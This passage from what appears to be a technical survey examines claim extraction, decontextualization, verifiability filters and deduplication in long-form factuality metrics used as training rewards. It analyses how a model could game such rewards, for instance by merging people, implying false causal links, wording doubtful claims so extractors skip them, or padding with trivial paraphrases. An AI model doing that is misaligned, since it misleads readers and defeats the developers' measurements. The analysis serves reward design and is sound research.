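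This happened to 3.9 per cent of the claims with SAFE's prompt and 13.4 per cent with the simpler one. Some of the additions were necessary, such as "In the US" before "all taxes must be paid by April 15". After reading the cases, Gunjal and Durrett judged that 1.7 per cent of the claims with SAFE's prompt and 9.6 per cent with the simpler one contained more than they needed. In a biography with 40 claims, that would be about one claim and four claims respectively. An unnecessary detail lowers the score only if it is false or missing from the evidence, so these claims are at risk of a wrong verdict but won't necessarily receive one.

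#### Ambiguous names

Gunjal and Durrett's other experiment tested whether claims had too little context. It used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, and the Wikipedia pages of everyone with that name. The verifier, AlignScore, compared each claim with each page. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and, for a supported claim, the support came from the right person's page. Accuracy is given as a percentage.

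| Form of the claim | Average words | All claims | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic claim, not rewritten | 7.6 | 68.7 | 77.5 | 22.4 |
| SAFE's prompt | 9.9 | 73.4 | 81.3 | 31.9 |
| Simpler prompt | 15.6 | 76.2 | 84.3 | 33.6 |
| Molecular claim | 15.0 | 74.7 | 81.5 | 38.8 |

Every kind of rewriting helped, and the simpler prompt had the best overall accuracy. The last column matters most for a reward, because a model earns credit for each unsupported claim that the verifier accepts. Molecular claims did best there, but the verifier still got about six in ten unsupported claims wrong.

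Longer claims had a drawback too, as true claims that matched none of the pages rose from 1.8 per cent of the sample with atomic claims to 4.8 per cent with molecular ones. But true claims that matched several people's pages fell from 16.2 to 9.2 per cent.

The main evidence for molecular claims over the simpler prompt is a manual review of 25 claims. Gunjal and Durrett judged that 52 per cent of the molecular versions had the right amount of context, compared with 24 per cent for SAFE's prompt and 16 per cent for the simpler one. SAFE's prompt never added too much context, but it left 76 per cent of the claims ambiguous. The ranking is plausible, but the percentages are rough because the sample is so small.

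### Split first or rewrite first

When an extractor both splits and rewrites text, the order of the two steps changes the list of claims. *DNDSCORE* (short for "decomposition and decontextualization"; Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) compares the options. It illustrates the problem with an invented biography that moves the film director Quentin Tarantino, born in 1963, to the early twentieth century. One sentence reads "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema."

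Splitting alone gives three claims: he was a director, he worked in 1930s cinema, and he was highly influential in directing. Only the date is wrong, so the sentence scores 2/3.

If the extractor splits the sentence first and then rewrites each claim, "He was a director" becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". The rewriting also adds the rest of the sentence to the other two claims, which undoes the split because all three now resemble the original sentence. Each claim contains the false date, so the score is 0/3.

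If rewriting comes before splitting, "Quentin Tarantino, an American filmmaker" replaces "He" in the sentence. The new sentence splits into four claims, including the extra claim "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker", and the score is 3/4. This extra claim appears and earns credit every time the rewriter adds the phrase to a sentence.

Wanner and colleagues also wrote a prompt that splits an answer into small claims and rewrites each one to be understandable on its own, all in one call to the language model. The model returns each small claim next to its rewritten form. The verifier receives both, along with the source document, and is told to judge only the small claim and use the rest as context. They call the resulting score DnDScore. For Tarantino, the verifier would judge "He was a director" and use the rewritten form to work out who "he" is.

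#### How far the scores moved

Wanner and colleagues scored the FActScore study's biographies from 12 language models, using Russellian splitting and molecular rewriting. The last column gives the score after a filter removed repeated and uninformative claims.

| What the verifier judges | Claims per biography | Score (%) | Score after filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small claims alone | 43.5 | 33.0 | 32.3 |
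| Claims split, then rewritten | 43.5 | 46.0 | 43.5 |
| Claims from sentences rewritten, then split | 45.5 | 44.6 | 40.9 |
| Rewritten claims from the joint prompt | 36.0 | 47.7 | 45.7 |
| Small claims, with the original sentence as context | 43.5 | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| Small claims, with their rewritten forms as context | 43.5 | 46.4 | 46.8 |
| Small claims from the joint prompt, with their rewritten forms as context | 36.0 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
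| Claims from rewritten sentences, with the rewritten sentence as context | 45.5 | 61.5 | 59.2 |

Scores for the same biographies range from 33.0 to 61.5. This 28.5-point range is wider than the 16-point gap between InstructGPT and ChatGPT in the original human evaluation.

Rewriting the small claims raised the score by 13 points without changing the number of claims. Across these biographies, adding context evidently helped more claims pass than false context caused to fail, although rewriting did make true claims fail in the Tarantino example. The increase also suggests another reason why the Russellian method scored low in the earlier comparison of splitting methods. Some of its very small claims may have failed because the verifier could not interpret them.

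Repetition explains only part of the increase. Filtering out repeated claims lowered the score by 3.7 points when sentences were rewritten before splitting, compared with 0.7 points when they were only split into small claims. After filtering, the score was still almost nine points higher with rewriting first than without rewriting.

The remedy raised the average score for claims that were split and then rewritten only from 46.0 to 46.4, but the score no longer fell when the filter removed repeated claims. The highest score, 61.5, is more doubtful because it came from rewriting first, which lets the added details become claims, and from a verifier with only 7 billion parameters, which may have treated the context in its prompt as evidence. These averages show how sensitive the score is, but a higher score could mean either that the verifier wrongly rejected fewer claims or that it wrongly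 accepted more.

Newer systems still separate what the verifier reads from what it judges. ElementCheck (Wang et al.) gives the verifier the whole sentence with its pronouns resolved, even when it checks one link at a time, so that negations and attributions aren't lost. TriQua's qualifiers serve a similar purpose.

### The Lindqvist answer with added context

The Lindqvist answer scored 6/9 when split into small claims. Suppose that after splitting, the extractor adds "the chemist born in 1871" to every claim to identify her. The list now includes "Lindqvist, the chemist born in 1871, was Swedish" and "Lindqvist, the chemist born in 1871, won the Linnaeus Medal". The year is false, so a strict verifier rejects all nine claims, and this one error lowers the score to zero.

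Now suppose the extractor rewrites the sentences before splitting them and adds a true detail, "the Swedish chemist". The first sentence already contains this information. The other three gain the phrase, and each produces an extra claim, "Lindqvist was a Swedish chemist". All three extra claims pass, which raises the score to 9/12.

| Treatment | Supported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Small claims, correctly interpreted | 6 of 9 | 0.67 |
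| False year added to every claim | 0 of 9 | 0.00 |
| True detail added before splitting | 9 of 12 | 0.75 |
| Either detail added after splitting, as context only | 6 of 9 | 0.67 |

The true detail also raises the detail level from six to nine, although it adds no new information to the answer. The last row is based on the assumption that the verifier follows its instructions and ignores the false year when judging the other claims. Even then, the year could cause errors earlier, because a search for a chemist born in 1871 may miss the right pages.

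In training, these effects would depend on what the model writes near the start of an answer, since the rewriter takes its identifying details from there. If the rewriter tends to add birth years, a wrong year at the start of a biography could make every later claim false. The model could avoid this by leaving out a doubtful year and opening with a safe label such as "the Swedish chemist". If the rewriter runs before the splitter, shorter sentences would help too, because the rewriter could add the label to each sentence and the splitter could then turn it into a separate claim each time.

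### When true claims add up to a false account

Missing context can also hide an error completely. If every claim passes, precision is 1, but a reader of the whole answer may still form a false belief.

#### Two people in one biography

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) examines biographies that combine several people. In one example, Meta's Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football figure of the same name. Wikipedia supports both claims, so the biography's FActScore is 100 per cent, although no such person existed.

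To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee picked 500 names at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. Each name belonged to 4.6 people on average. For each name, they retrieved five Wikipedia passages, which could describe different people, and asked language models to write a biography from them. The passages kept their titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the models often had enough information to tell the people apart.

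Their corrected measure, D-FActScore, works in three steps:

1. Group together the claims that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person.
2. Find the one person in Wikipedia who best matches each group.
3. Check every claim in the group against that person's page alone.

All the claims about Hanley form one group. If the swimmer is the best match for that group, the claim about the death year fails. Three annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models.

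| Model | FActScore (%) | D-FActScore (%) | People a reader would identify | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. Llama almost always wrote as if about one person, but often mixed in facts about others. The two measures rank Llama and Tulu in opposite orders. Chiang and Lee found that Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which kept its individual claims accurate, while Tulu copied less and separated the people better. A reward based on FActScore would have favoured Llama's copying.

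The names and the mixed passages made confusion likely, so we can infer little from these rates about ordinary requests. The problem is also harder to measure automatically. When GPT-3.5 grouped the claims and ChatGPT checked them, the gap between Llama's two scores shrank from 16.4 points to 8.9. The automatic D-FActScore had a correlation of 0.75 with the human version for individual biographies. That is useful for comparing models but leaves many errors in a training signal.

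Decontextualization can catch some of these mixtures. "Dick Hanley died in 1970" passes, but "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970" should fail. But when Gunjal and Durrett tested ambiguous-name claims from this same dataset, their verifier still missed most of the unsupported ones. Restricting the evidence to one person's page is more reliable when such a page exists, though it makes the score stricter. In the comparison by Amatya and colleagues, the person's Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

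#### True events in a misleading order

A text about one person can also mislead if it rearranges events. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces a test for this called MontageLie. In the paper's opening example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who later leaves him and goes out with John. If the text puts the outing first, Amy appears to have provoked the violence, even though each event took place.

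Zheng and colleagues made MontageLie's 1,303 items from books and television transcripts that already had summaries. GPT-4o-mini broke each summary into a chronological list of events. A program shuffled the list, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a new text from it one event at a time, with instructions to treat each event as happening after the previous ones.

Zheng and colleagues controlled the difficulty through the share of event pairs in the wrong order. For n events:

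shuffle degree = reversed pairs / (n(n − 1)/2)

Five events make ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events reverses one pair and gives a shuffle degree of 0.1. The easiest texts have a shuffle degree between 0.80 and 0.90, and the hardest between 0.05 and 0.15. Two people reviewed a sample of 200 shuffled texts and found that nearly all changed the story's meaning while keeping its events intact.

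The results use AUC-ROC, the percentage chance that a method scores a randomly chosen accurate text above a randomly chosen misleading one, so guessing gives 50.

| Method | Average | Hardest texts |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 50.5 | 49.7 |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.6 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, judging the whole text | 64.2 | 58.6 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 57.9 |

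FActScore did no better than guessing. A stronger verifier would not fix that, because a verifier that checks one claim at a time never receives the order of events. A stronger model judging the whole text might well do better than GPT-4o-mini did here.

DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own method. It separates events from descriptions that don't depend on time, checks them all, and then compares the order of the correct events in the text with their order in the source:

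DoveScore = α × (share of events correct) × (1 − shuffle degree) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions correct)

Here α is the share of all claims that are events. If a text has four true events and two true descriptions but reverses two of the six event pairs, its factual precision is 1, while its DoveScore is 4/6 × 1 × 4/6 + 2/6 × 1, or about 0.78. On the benchmark, DoveScore gained only one point over asking the same model to judge the whole text, and it did slightly worse on the hardest texts. It also needs a source that covers all the events in order, which a web search for separate claims may not provide.

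A text can also connect true facts falsely with a word like "because". Chiang and Lee imagine a text claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because no mountain in Japan is higher than Mount Fuji. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't explain the first. D-FActScore doesn't catch this error either. An extractor could list the causal link as a separate claim, but rewriting each half to stand alone tends to remove the connecting word. When a text only suggests the link, there is no connecting word to extract, and the definition from Choi and colleagues deliberately excludes such suggestions.

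#### What a model could gain

Suppose the model in training has search results about two Lindqvists, with eight facts about a chemist and seven about a botanist. If it writes only about the chemist, it makes eight supported claims, with a precision of 1 and an F1@20 of 0.57. If it merges the two women, it makes 15 supported claims, so precision is still 1 and F1@20 rises to 0.86. A reward that increases with the amount of supported detail therefore gives the merged answer a higher score. Checking every claim against the chemist's page lowers the merged answer's precision to 0.53 and its F1@20 to 0.46, below the 0.57 for the answer about the chemist alone.

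Rearranging events brings no such direct gain, because two answers with the same claims in a different order get the same score, so GRPO doesn't favor either. The reward does favor implying a doubtful connection over stating it. Suppose Lindqvist criticised her rector and lost her post for unrelated reasons. An answer that says she lost the post *because* she criticised him scores 2/3 if the extractor lists the causal link as a separate claim and the verifier rejects it. An answer that just places the two facts side by side scores 2/2, and many readers will draw the same false conclusion.

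It is unknown whether models learn either habit from claim-by-claim rewards. Chiang and Lee tested general-purpose chat models, so the mixtures they found arose without such a reward, and Zheng and colleagues constructed their misleading texts on purpose. When Amatya and colleagues retrained five factuality methods, they described other forms of reward hacking, mainly true but off-topic claims and very short answers. This is only weak evidence that models don't learn these habits, because the study's main measure for long answers, VeriScore, also checks claims one at a time and would give credit for many mixtures and almost any rearrangement.

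## Deciding which statements count as checkable

So far the last sentence of the Lindqvist answer, "Many consider her the finest chemist of her day", has counted as a failed claim because no evidence could settle it. A **verifiability filter** drops such statements before the verifier checks anything. Without that sentence, precision rises from 6/9 to 6/8 (0.75) with small claims and from 2/5 to 2/4 (0.50) with large ones.

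### What happens without a filter

One opinion in a biography barely lowers its precision, but other kinds of answers consist largely of opinions or advice. Suppose someone asks how to look after a cast-iron pan, and the model gives six facts about iron and rust and six pieces of advice, such as "try drying it on the stove". If the extractor lists all twelve as claims and the verifier finds no support for the advice, precision is 0.50. The model could raise it to 1.00 by leaving out the advice the person wanted.

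FActScore and SAFE both extract every statement, whether or not it can be checked. Among the claims that SAFE's prompts produced, Song and colleagues found "I am 1000% better", "My grandpa assembled a TV", and a comparison between a plant pigment and a superhero's cape. The comparison might help a reader, but it can't be confirmed in an encyclopedia. A reward built on such lists discourages analogies and examples as well as advice.

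Some training rewards still don't filter out uncheckable statements. The one in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) splits a model's reasoning into sentences, has a language model judge whether the evidence supports each one, and averages the results over all the sentences. A sentence that only plans the next step therefore counts as much as a factual one.

### VeriScore's filter

VeriScore filters for verifiable claims in its extraction prompt. Song and colleagues define these as claims that "describe a single event or state with all necessary modifiers". An event is a change, such as the founding of Nvidia in California in 1993. A state is a condition that holds, such as Westborough being a town in Massachusetts. The prompt also tells the extractor to leave out stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions, advice and instructions. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version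 of the same procedure, adds a requirement that reliable outside sources should be able to confirm or refute the claim.

The extractor works on one marked sentence at a time. It also receives the question, up to three sentences before the marked one and up to one after it, and uses them to replace pronouns and vague references, so it doesn't need SAFE's separate rewriting step. In one example from the prompt, a sentence quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett on lost youth, then speculates that the sport's history might have been different if he had played elsewhere. The correct output is only the claim that Garnett said those words.

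To test the filter, Song and colleagues took 15 texts from each of eight sources, including biographies, web pages, fiction and personal stories from Reddit. Three annotators compared VeriScore's list of claims for each text with SAFE's and chose the one with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements, and hesitated in 19 of those. However, the comparison somewhat favoured VeriScore, because Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance check, which removes some claims.

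They also counted how many claims the extractor found per sentence in GPT-4's answers to different kinds of prompts:

| Kind of text | Verifiable claims per sentence |
|---|---|
| Fiction | 0.03 |
| Everyday chatbot requests | 0.92 |
| Explanations for lay readers | 1.71 |
| Answers to history questions | 1.90 |
| Biographies | 2.08 |
| Continuations of recent non-fiction books | 2.31 |

The stories averaged 34 sentences, so an extractor without a filter would have produced dozens of claims about invented people from each one.

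Song and colleagues scored 16 models in 2024 and found that a model's score on one kind of text often predicted its score on another poorly. Google's small Gemma 2B scored 60.7 out of 100 on general factual questions and 4.6 on biographies. GPT-4o had the best average, but a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters beat it on everyday chatbot requests. A developer who tests a reward only on biographies may therefore learn little about how it behaves on other kinds of text.

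Those models are now obsolete, but VeriScore is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure, and Chen and colleagues built their training reward on it. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) uses VeriScore's verdicts to correct the confidence scores in its training data.

#### Statements that the search can't settle

A claim can pass the filter and still be impossible to check with the verifier's search results. One claim in the VeriScore study was that Germany "is maintaining its competitive edge in a rapidly changing global landscape". The claim describes a state, as the definition requires, but judging it would require a large body of economic evidence, and VeriScore gives the verifier at most ten search snippets.

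Song and colleagues looked more closely at 15 claims their annotators had marked as inconclusive. Reading the full web pages confirmed only one. Two were too vague to check, and further searching on the other 12 found only weak evidence against one. The filter therefore removes part of the unfair penalty, but a model that explains causes or trends still loses credit for statements that may well be true.

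Some statements that are not claims also get past the filter. Two annotators for Amatya and colleagues reviewed 300 statements that VeriScore had extracted, and both judged that 24 of them were not claims.

### Claimify and the option to refuse

VeriScore's prompt does everything in one step. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, divide the work into three. Their extractor, Claimify, takes a question and an answer and passes each sentence of the answer through these stages:

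1. **Selection.** A language model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable. If only part of it does, the model rewrites the sentence to keep that part. A sentence about "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second keeps the number and loses the adjective.
2. **Disambiguation.** The model looks for wording with more than one possible meaning and tries to resolve it from the question and the surrounding sentences.
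3. **Decomposition.** The model splits the sentence into claims that make sense alone. It puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", because inferred details are less reliable than stated ones.

The second stage is the most unusual, because other extractors either ignore ambiguity or treat it as always resolvable. Claimify handles two types. In "They will update the policy next year", the reader may not know who "they" are or which year is meant. In "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", both companies may have made progress in both fields, or each in only one. If a group of readers probably wouldn't agree on the meaning, Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence, even when other parts of it are clear.

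In the first two stages, the model processes each sentence three times, and the sentence moves on only if it passes at least twice. This should make the filter more consistent, but it requires many more calls to the model.

#### How much each extractor misses

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other extractors on three measures, using 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. All four extractors used GPT-4o. One of the other three was the joint prompt from Wanner and colleagues, which splits and rewrites in one call.

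**Entailment** is the share of claims that follow from the original text.

**Coverage** compares the claims with the contents of each sentence. A language model breaks the sentence into elements, labels each one as verifiable or not, and checks whether the claims include it. For "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", the claims should include both numbers and leave out "iconic".

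**Decontextualization** is about whether missing context changes a claim's verdict. A language model writes the fullest version of each claim, and the original and full versions are searched and checked separately. For example, "John Smith supports government regulations" might fail because he opposed them in another field, while the full version, about his comments on electric vehicles in a podcast, passes. A claim does well if the added context doesn't change the verdict and the short version didn't pass on evidence about something else.

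The table gives percentages, with the last column based on Google searches.

| Extractor | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable elements missed | Unverifiable elements extracted | Claims with enough context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0 | 12.4 | 11.2 | 80.6 |
| Joint prompt | 89.1 | 7.8 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| SAFE | 96.6 | 12.6 | 73.8 | 78.2 |
| VeriScore | 99.2 | 43.9 | 3.1 | 78.3 |

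The joint prompt and SAFE extract claims from nearly every sentence, so they miss little, but annotators found factual claims in only 63 per cent of sentences. VeriScore's strict filter discards almost half of the verifiable content. Song and colleagues' annotators still strongly preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's, perhaps because an absurd claim is easier to notice than a missing one. The methods differ only slightly in context.

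Claimify achieved a good balance partly because the test used its developers' own definition of "verifiable." Metropolitansky and Larson wrote both the extractor's prompt and the annotators' guidelines, and several example sentences appear in both. One of them was also an annotator, whose label usually settled disagreements. There is no neutral definition to use instead. In the first practice round, the annotators' agreement was only 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.72 after they discussed their disagreements.

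The coverage test also left out the sentences that Claimify refused to process, but this probably had little effect on the results. Metropolitansky and Larson excluded 9 per cent of all sentences. Fragments, headings and other unusable text made up about 8 percentage points of that, so refusals account for roughly 1 per cent of all sentences.

The effect of missing content on a reward depends on which statements the extractor misses. If they are as accurate as the rest, precision stays about the same and only the detail level falls. If the extractor is more likely to miss false statements, measured precision is too high, and a model could learn to phrase them so that it does.

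### Wording a doubtful statement so that it doesn't count

Suppose an answer has T claims, S of them supported, and the model could add a statement with probability q of being supported. The extractor lists the statement if it is plainly worded, but precision doesn't change if the wording causes the extractor to skip it.

stated plainly: expected precision = (S + q) / (T + 1)

skipped: precision = S / T

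The skipped version scores higher whenever q is less than S/T, that is, when the statement is less likely to pass than the answer's average claim. If six of eight claims are supported, plainly adding a statement with a 60 per cent chance of passing lowers expected precision from 0.750 to 0.733. The threshold rises as the model improves. At a precision of 0.95, the model gains from having a statement skipped even when it has a 90 per cent chance of being right.

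Leaving the statement out earns the same precision as hinting at it. But a hint makes the answer look more complete, so hinting may score higher if the reward also includes a helpfulness rating.

F1@K reduces the incentive because each supported claim also adds to recall. While S is below K, the score is 2S/(T + K), and skipping gives a higher score only if q is less than S/(T + K). In the example, with K at 20, this lowers the threshold from 75 per cent to 21 per cent. Once the answer has K supported claims, recall stops rising and the threshold is S/T again.

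There are several ways to word a doubtful claim about Lindqvist's medal so that an extractor might skip it:

| Wording | Why an extractor might skip it |
|---|---|
| "Lindqvist may have won the Linnaeus Medal." | It is speculation |
| "Her work brought her the highest recognition." | It is too general to check |
| "Was the Linnaeus Medal the peak of her career?" | It is a question |
| "Many feel that the Linnaeus Medal was hers by right." | It is an opinion |
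| "She and her brother won the Linnaeus Medal and the Uppsala Prize." | It is unclear who won which |

Current prompts allow most of these. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which rewards models for factual reasoning, tells its extractor to "Remove subjective opinions, speculation, reasoning steps, and discourse connectors". An output with no extracted facts gets a factual reward of zero, which is better than the negative reward for an output whose facts mostly fail. Claimify's selection stage dropped a sentence about regenerative medicine because it contained the word "could". The last row of the table would exploit Claimify's ambiguity rule, which excludes the whole sentence.

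Methods treat opinions less consistently. VeriScore's prompt excludes them, but Claimify's prompt keeps a sentence about what some economists expect from a new regulation, because it is a fact that they expect it. Claimify might therefore also keep "Many consider her the finest chemist of her day." The verifier would then check whether many people consider her the finest, which is easier to support than the claim that she was.

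If a model is unsure about the medal, "may have won" is more honest than "won", and a good reward would encourage it. A precision reward with a filter can't encourage only honest hedges, because it ignores honest and evasive expressions of doubt alike. The vague and rhetorical versions are worse for the reader because they suggest a prize without warning that it may not exist.

### Evidence from trained models

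The argument so far is an inference from the formula and the prompts. Direct evidence would be a model that, after training, worded more of its doubtful statements in ways the extractor skips than it did before. The studies of trained models discussed here describe related behaviour, but none describes this change.

The closest case is the brief or uninformative answers in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. They may contain vague sentences that yield no claims, or they may just contain less. The padding that Chen and colleagues saw is different because it gives the extractor more claims to find. When Amatya and colleagues trained a model with Chen and colleagues' reward, the average number of claims in a biography fell from 27.6 to 25.4. This small drop could have many causes, and the number of claims per answer can't show whether more sentences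 yielded no claims.

Xie and colleagues found some evidence that their model did not learn to evade fact extraction on a large scale. The share of its reasoning text covered by extracted facts rose early in training and stayed higher, whereas widespread evasion should have lowered it. But the reward also depended on answering each question correctly, which gave the model a reason to use definite facts. The average could also have risen even if the model evaded extraction in the few sentences where it was unsure.

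This gives little reason for confidence either way. A developer could check for the behaviour with fairly little effort by comparing the share of sentences without claims before and after training, then reading a sample of the skipped sentences.

### Remedies and their costs

#### Extracting hedged statements

An extractor could turn "Lindqvist may have won the Linnaeus Medal" into the claim that she won it, with a label to show that the answer was tentative. If a hedged claim counted in full, the model would have no reason to express doubt, because a wrong guess would cost the same either way. One option is to give it half the weight of a plain claim, both in the number of supported claims and in the total. Starting from six supported claims out of eight, expected precision would be:

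| Chance of support | Stated plainly | Hedged, at half weight | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.767 | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| 30 per cent | 0.700 | 0.724 | 0.750 |

The model now earns the most reward by stating a claim plainly when it is likely to be true. When a claim is unlikely to be true, hedging it reduces the reward less than stating it plainly, but leaving it out is better still.

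Hedged statements are hard to extract correctly. An extractor that turns "she may have won the medal" into "she won the medal" has made a mistake by the usual standard, because the original doesn't entail the new claim. Without the hedge, the verifier judges something that the answer never asserted. Opinions and beliefs are even harder. From "Many believe she won the medal", the extractor should probably take the claim that she won. From "Many chemists of her day believed in the ether", it should take the claim about what the chemists believed, because a verifier that checked whether the ether existed would reject a true statement.

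Keeping the hedge in the claim avoids this problem but creates another, because almost any evidence is compatible with "may have". Even people disagree about such words. One of Song and colleagues' annotators marked as inconclusive a claim about traits that parents "can" choose, because the evidence said only that they "could".

#### Counting skipped sentences

A reward could also charge a small amount for every sentence that yields no claims. If U is the number of such sentences and c is the charge for each:

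adjusted precision = S / (T + cU)

When c is 0, skipped sentences don't affect the score, and when c is 1, each lowers it as much as a failed claim. Suppose c is 0.25 and the answer again has six supported claims out of eight, with no skipped sentences. Wording another statement evasively then gives a higher expected score than making it checkable only if the statement has less than a 55 per cent chance of support, compared with 75 per cent when c is 0.

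The penalty brings back some of the original unfairness, since the model again loses points for useful advice. The penalty would be very large for fiction and moderate for everyday requests. Penalizing only an increase over the untrained model's answer to the same prompt would be fairer. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* reports a related comparison that rewarded the number of claims relative to the original model's answer. The answers became longer, but the conflict between accuracy and detail remained.

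Counting whole sentences also misses evasion within a sentence that contains another claim. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, offers a finer measure called completeness. A small classifier reads all the extracted claims together and estimates the probability that they cover the original text. Huang trained it on summaries from Wikipedia, deleting some claims at random to create incomplete lists. It was 99 per cent accurate on similar data but only 72 per cent on MultiNLI, a general test of whether one text follows from another, so it may be unreliable on conversational answers. A low score can mean that the extractor missed a fact or that it rightly dropped advice.

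Metropolitansky and Larson's coverage test does make that distinction, but it needs several calls to a large model. Their evaluations took about 145 hours in all, compared with 10 hours to run the extractors. That makes the test better suited to occasional checks than to scoring every answer during training.

#### Requiring a minimum share of checkable content

A simpler rule rejects any answer in which too little is checkable. Liu and Wang include such a threshold in their reward, with a penalty of −1 for answers below it. A threshold is easy to compute and lets the model include some advice or opinion.

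Requiring a minimum share of checkable sentences also leaves room for some evasion. If 80 per cent of sentences must contain a claim, a model writing a 20-sentence biography can word four doubtful statements too vaguely to be checked, without penalty. A threshold strict enough to prevent this in biographies would reject most good answers to requests for advice, so a developer would need different thresholds for different kinds of prompts. A model that falls short can also add checkable sentences that are certain to pass, such as "Lindqvist was a person", instead of making its vague sentences more specific.

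## Removing repeated, trivial and irrelevant claims

With small claims and a verifiability filter, the Lindqvist answer scores 6/8, or 0.75. Suppose the model adds five paraphrases of "She was a scientist", such as "She worked as a scientist" and "Her profession was science". All five pass, so precision rises to 11/13, or 0.85, although the answer contains no new information and still has both errors.

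"She was a chemist" already implies that she was a scientist. If the extractor removes all the claims that only repeat this, the padding has no effect:

| Treatment | Original answer | With five paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Small claims, nothing removed | 6/8 = 0.75 | 11/13 = 0.85 |
| Small claims, "scientist" claims removed | 5/7 = 0.71 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Large claims, nothing removed | 2/4 = 0.50 | 7/9 = 0.78 |
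| Large claims, "scientist" claims removed | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

Applying the same rule to the whole list of small claims would also remove "She won the medal", because "She won it in 1902" implies it. Precision would then be 4/6, or 0.67.

One extra claim that is certain to pass raises precision by:

(S + 1)/(T + 1) − S/T = (T − S) / (T(T + 1))

T − S is the number of failed claims, so among answers with the same number of claims, padding helps the least accurate most and does not help a perfect answer. F1@K makes the problem worse, because each repeat also counts towards recall. With K at 20, the five paraphrases raise the F1 of the small-claim version from 0.43 to 0.67.

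The extractor can also produce repeats. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split a statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. If the museum's ranking were wrong, the answer would still get credit for the first two. They also found trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number".

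### How Core selects claims

*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a filter, also called Core, that works with any claim extractor. Before the claims reach the verifier, the filter removes those that overlap with others and those that are true of almost anything in the topic.

The first step uses an entailment model, a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, to compare every pair of claims in both directions. If either claim implies the other, Core can keep only one of them. For example, it can keep only one of "She was a chemist" and "She was a scientist", because the first implies the second. The same rule applies to paraphrases, which imply each other. Core can keep both "She was born in Uppsala" and "She was born in 1871", because neither implies the other.

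The entailment model also checks each claim against the sentence it came from, because extractors sometimes invent claims.

#### Finding the best compatible set

Removing one claim can make room for others, so Core considers the whole list at once. It gives each claim i a weight wᵢ and a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the claim stays and 0 if it goes. It then solves an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which the variables must be whole numbers:

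maximise Σ wᵢxᵢ

subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i implies claim j or the reverse

and Σ pᵢxᵢ ≤ 0

The last condition limits invented claims. The developer chooses p, the minimum share of selected claims that must follow from their source sentences. The value of pᵢ is p − 1 if a claim follows from its sentence and p if it doesn't. With p at 0.9, each faithful claim contributes −0.1 and each unfaithful one +0.9, so Core must select at least nine faithful claims for every unfaithful one.

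The weights only affect which claims stay. Factual precision still counts every selected claim equally.

#### Why equal weights favour the finest split

Suppose the list contains "Lindqvist was a Swedish chemist", "Lindqvist was Swedish" and "Lindqvist was a chemist". The first claim implies the other two, so Core can keep either the first claim or the other two. If every claim has a weight of 1, Core always keeps the two smaller claims, because their total weight is 2. More generally, when an extractor lists both a whole claim and its separate parts, equal weights always lead Core to keep the finest split available.

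Equal weights also fail when each claim is a vaguer version of the one before. Jiang and colleagues give the example of four claims about the astronaut Michael Collins: that he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969, that he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11, that he was a command module pilot, and that he was a pilot. Core can keep only one of the four, and with equal weights it might keep the vaguest, "Michael Collins was a pilot".

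#### Weighting claims by information

Core therefore gives more weight to claims that are harder to guess. The developer lists some trivial claims about the topic, which Jiang and colleagues call "bleached claims". Their list for biographies has nine, including that the subject is a person, breathes, exists, is famous and has some abilities. Write H for this list. The weight of a claim c is then:

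w(c) = −log P(c | H)

This is the surprisal of the claim, which is high when the claim is unlikely given only the trivial facts. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Claim | P(c given H) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist was a person | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| Lindqvist was a scientist | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| Lindqvist was a chemist | 0.01 | 4.6 |

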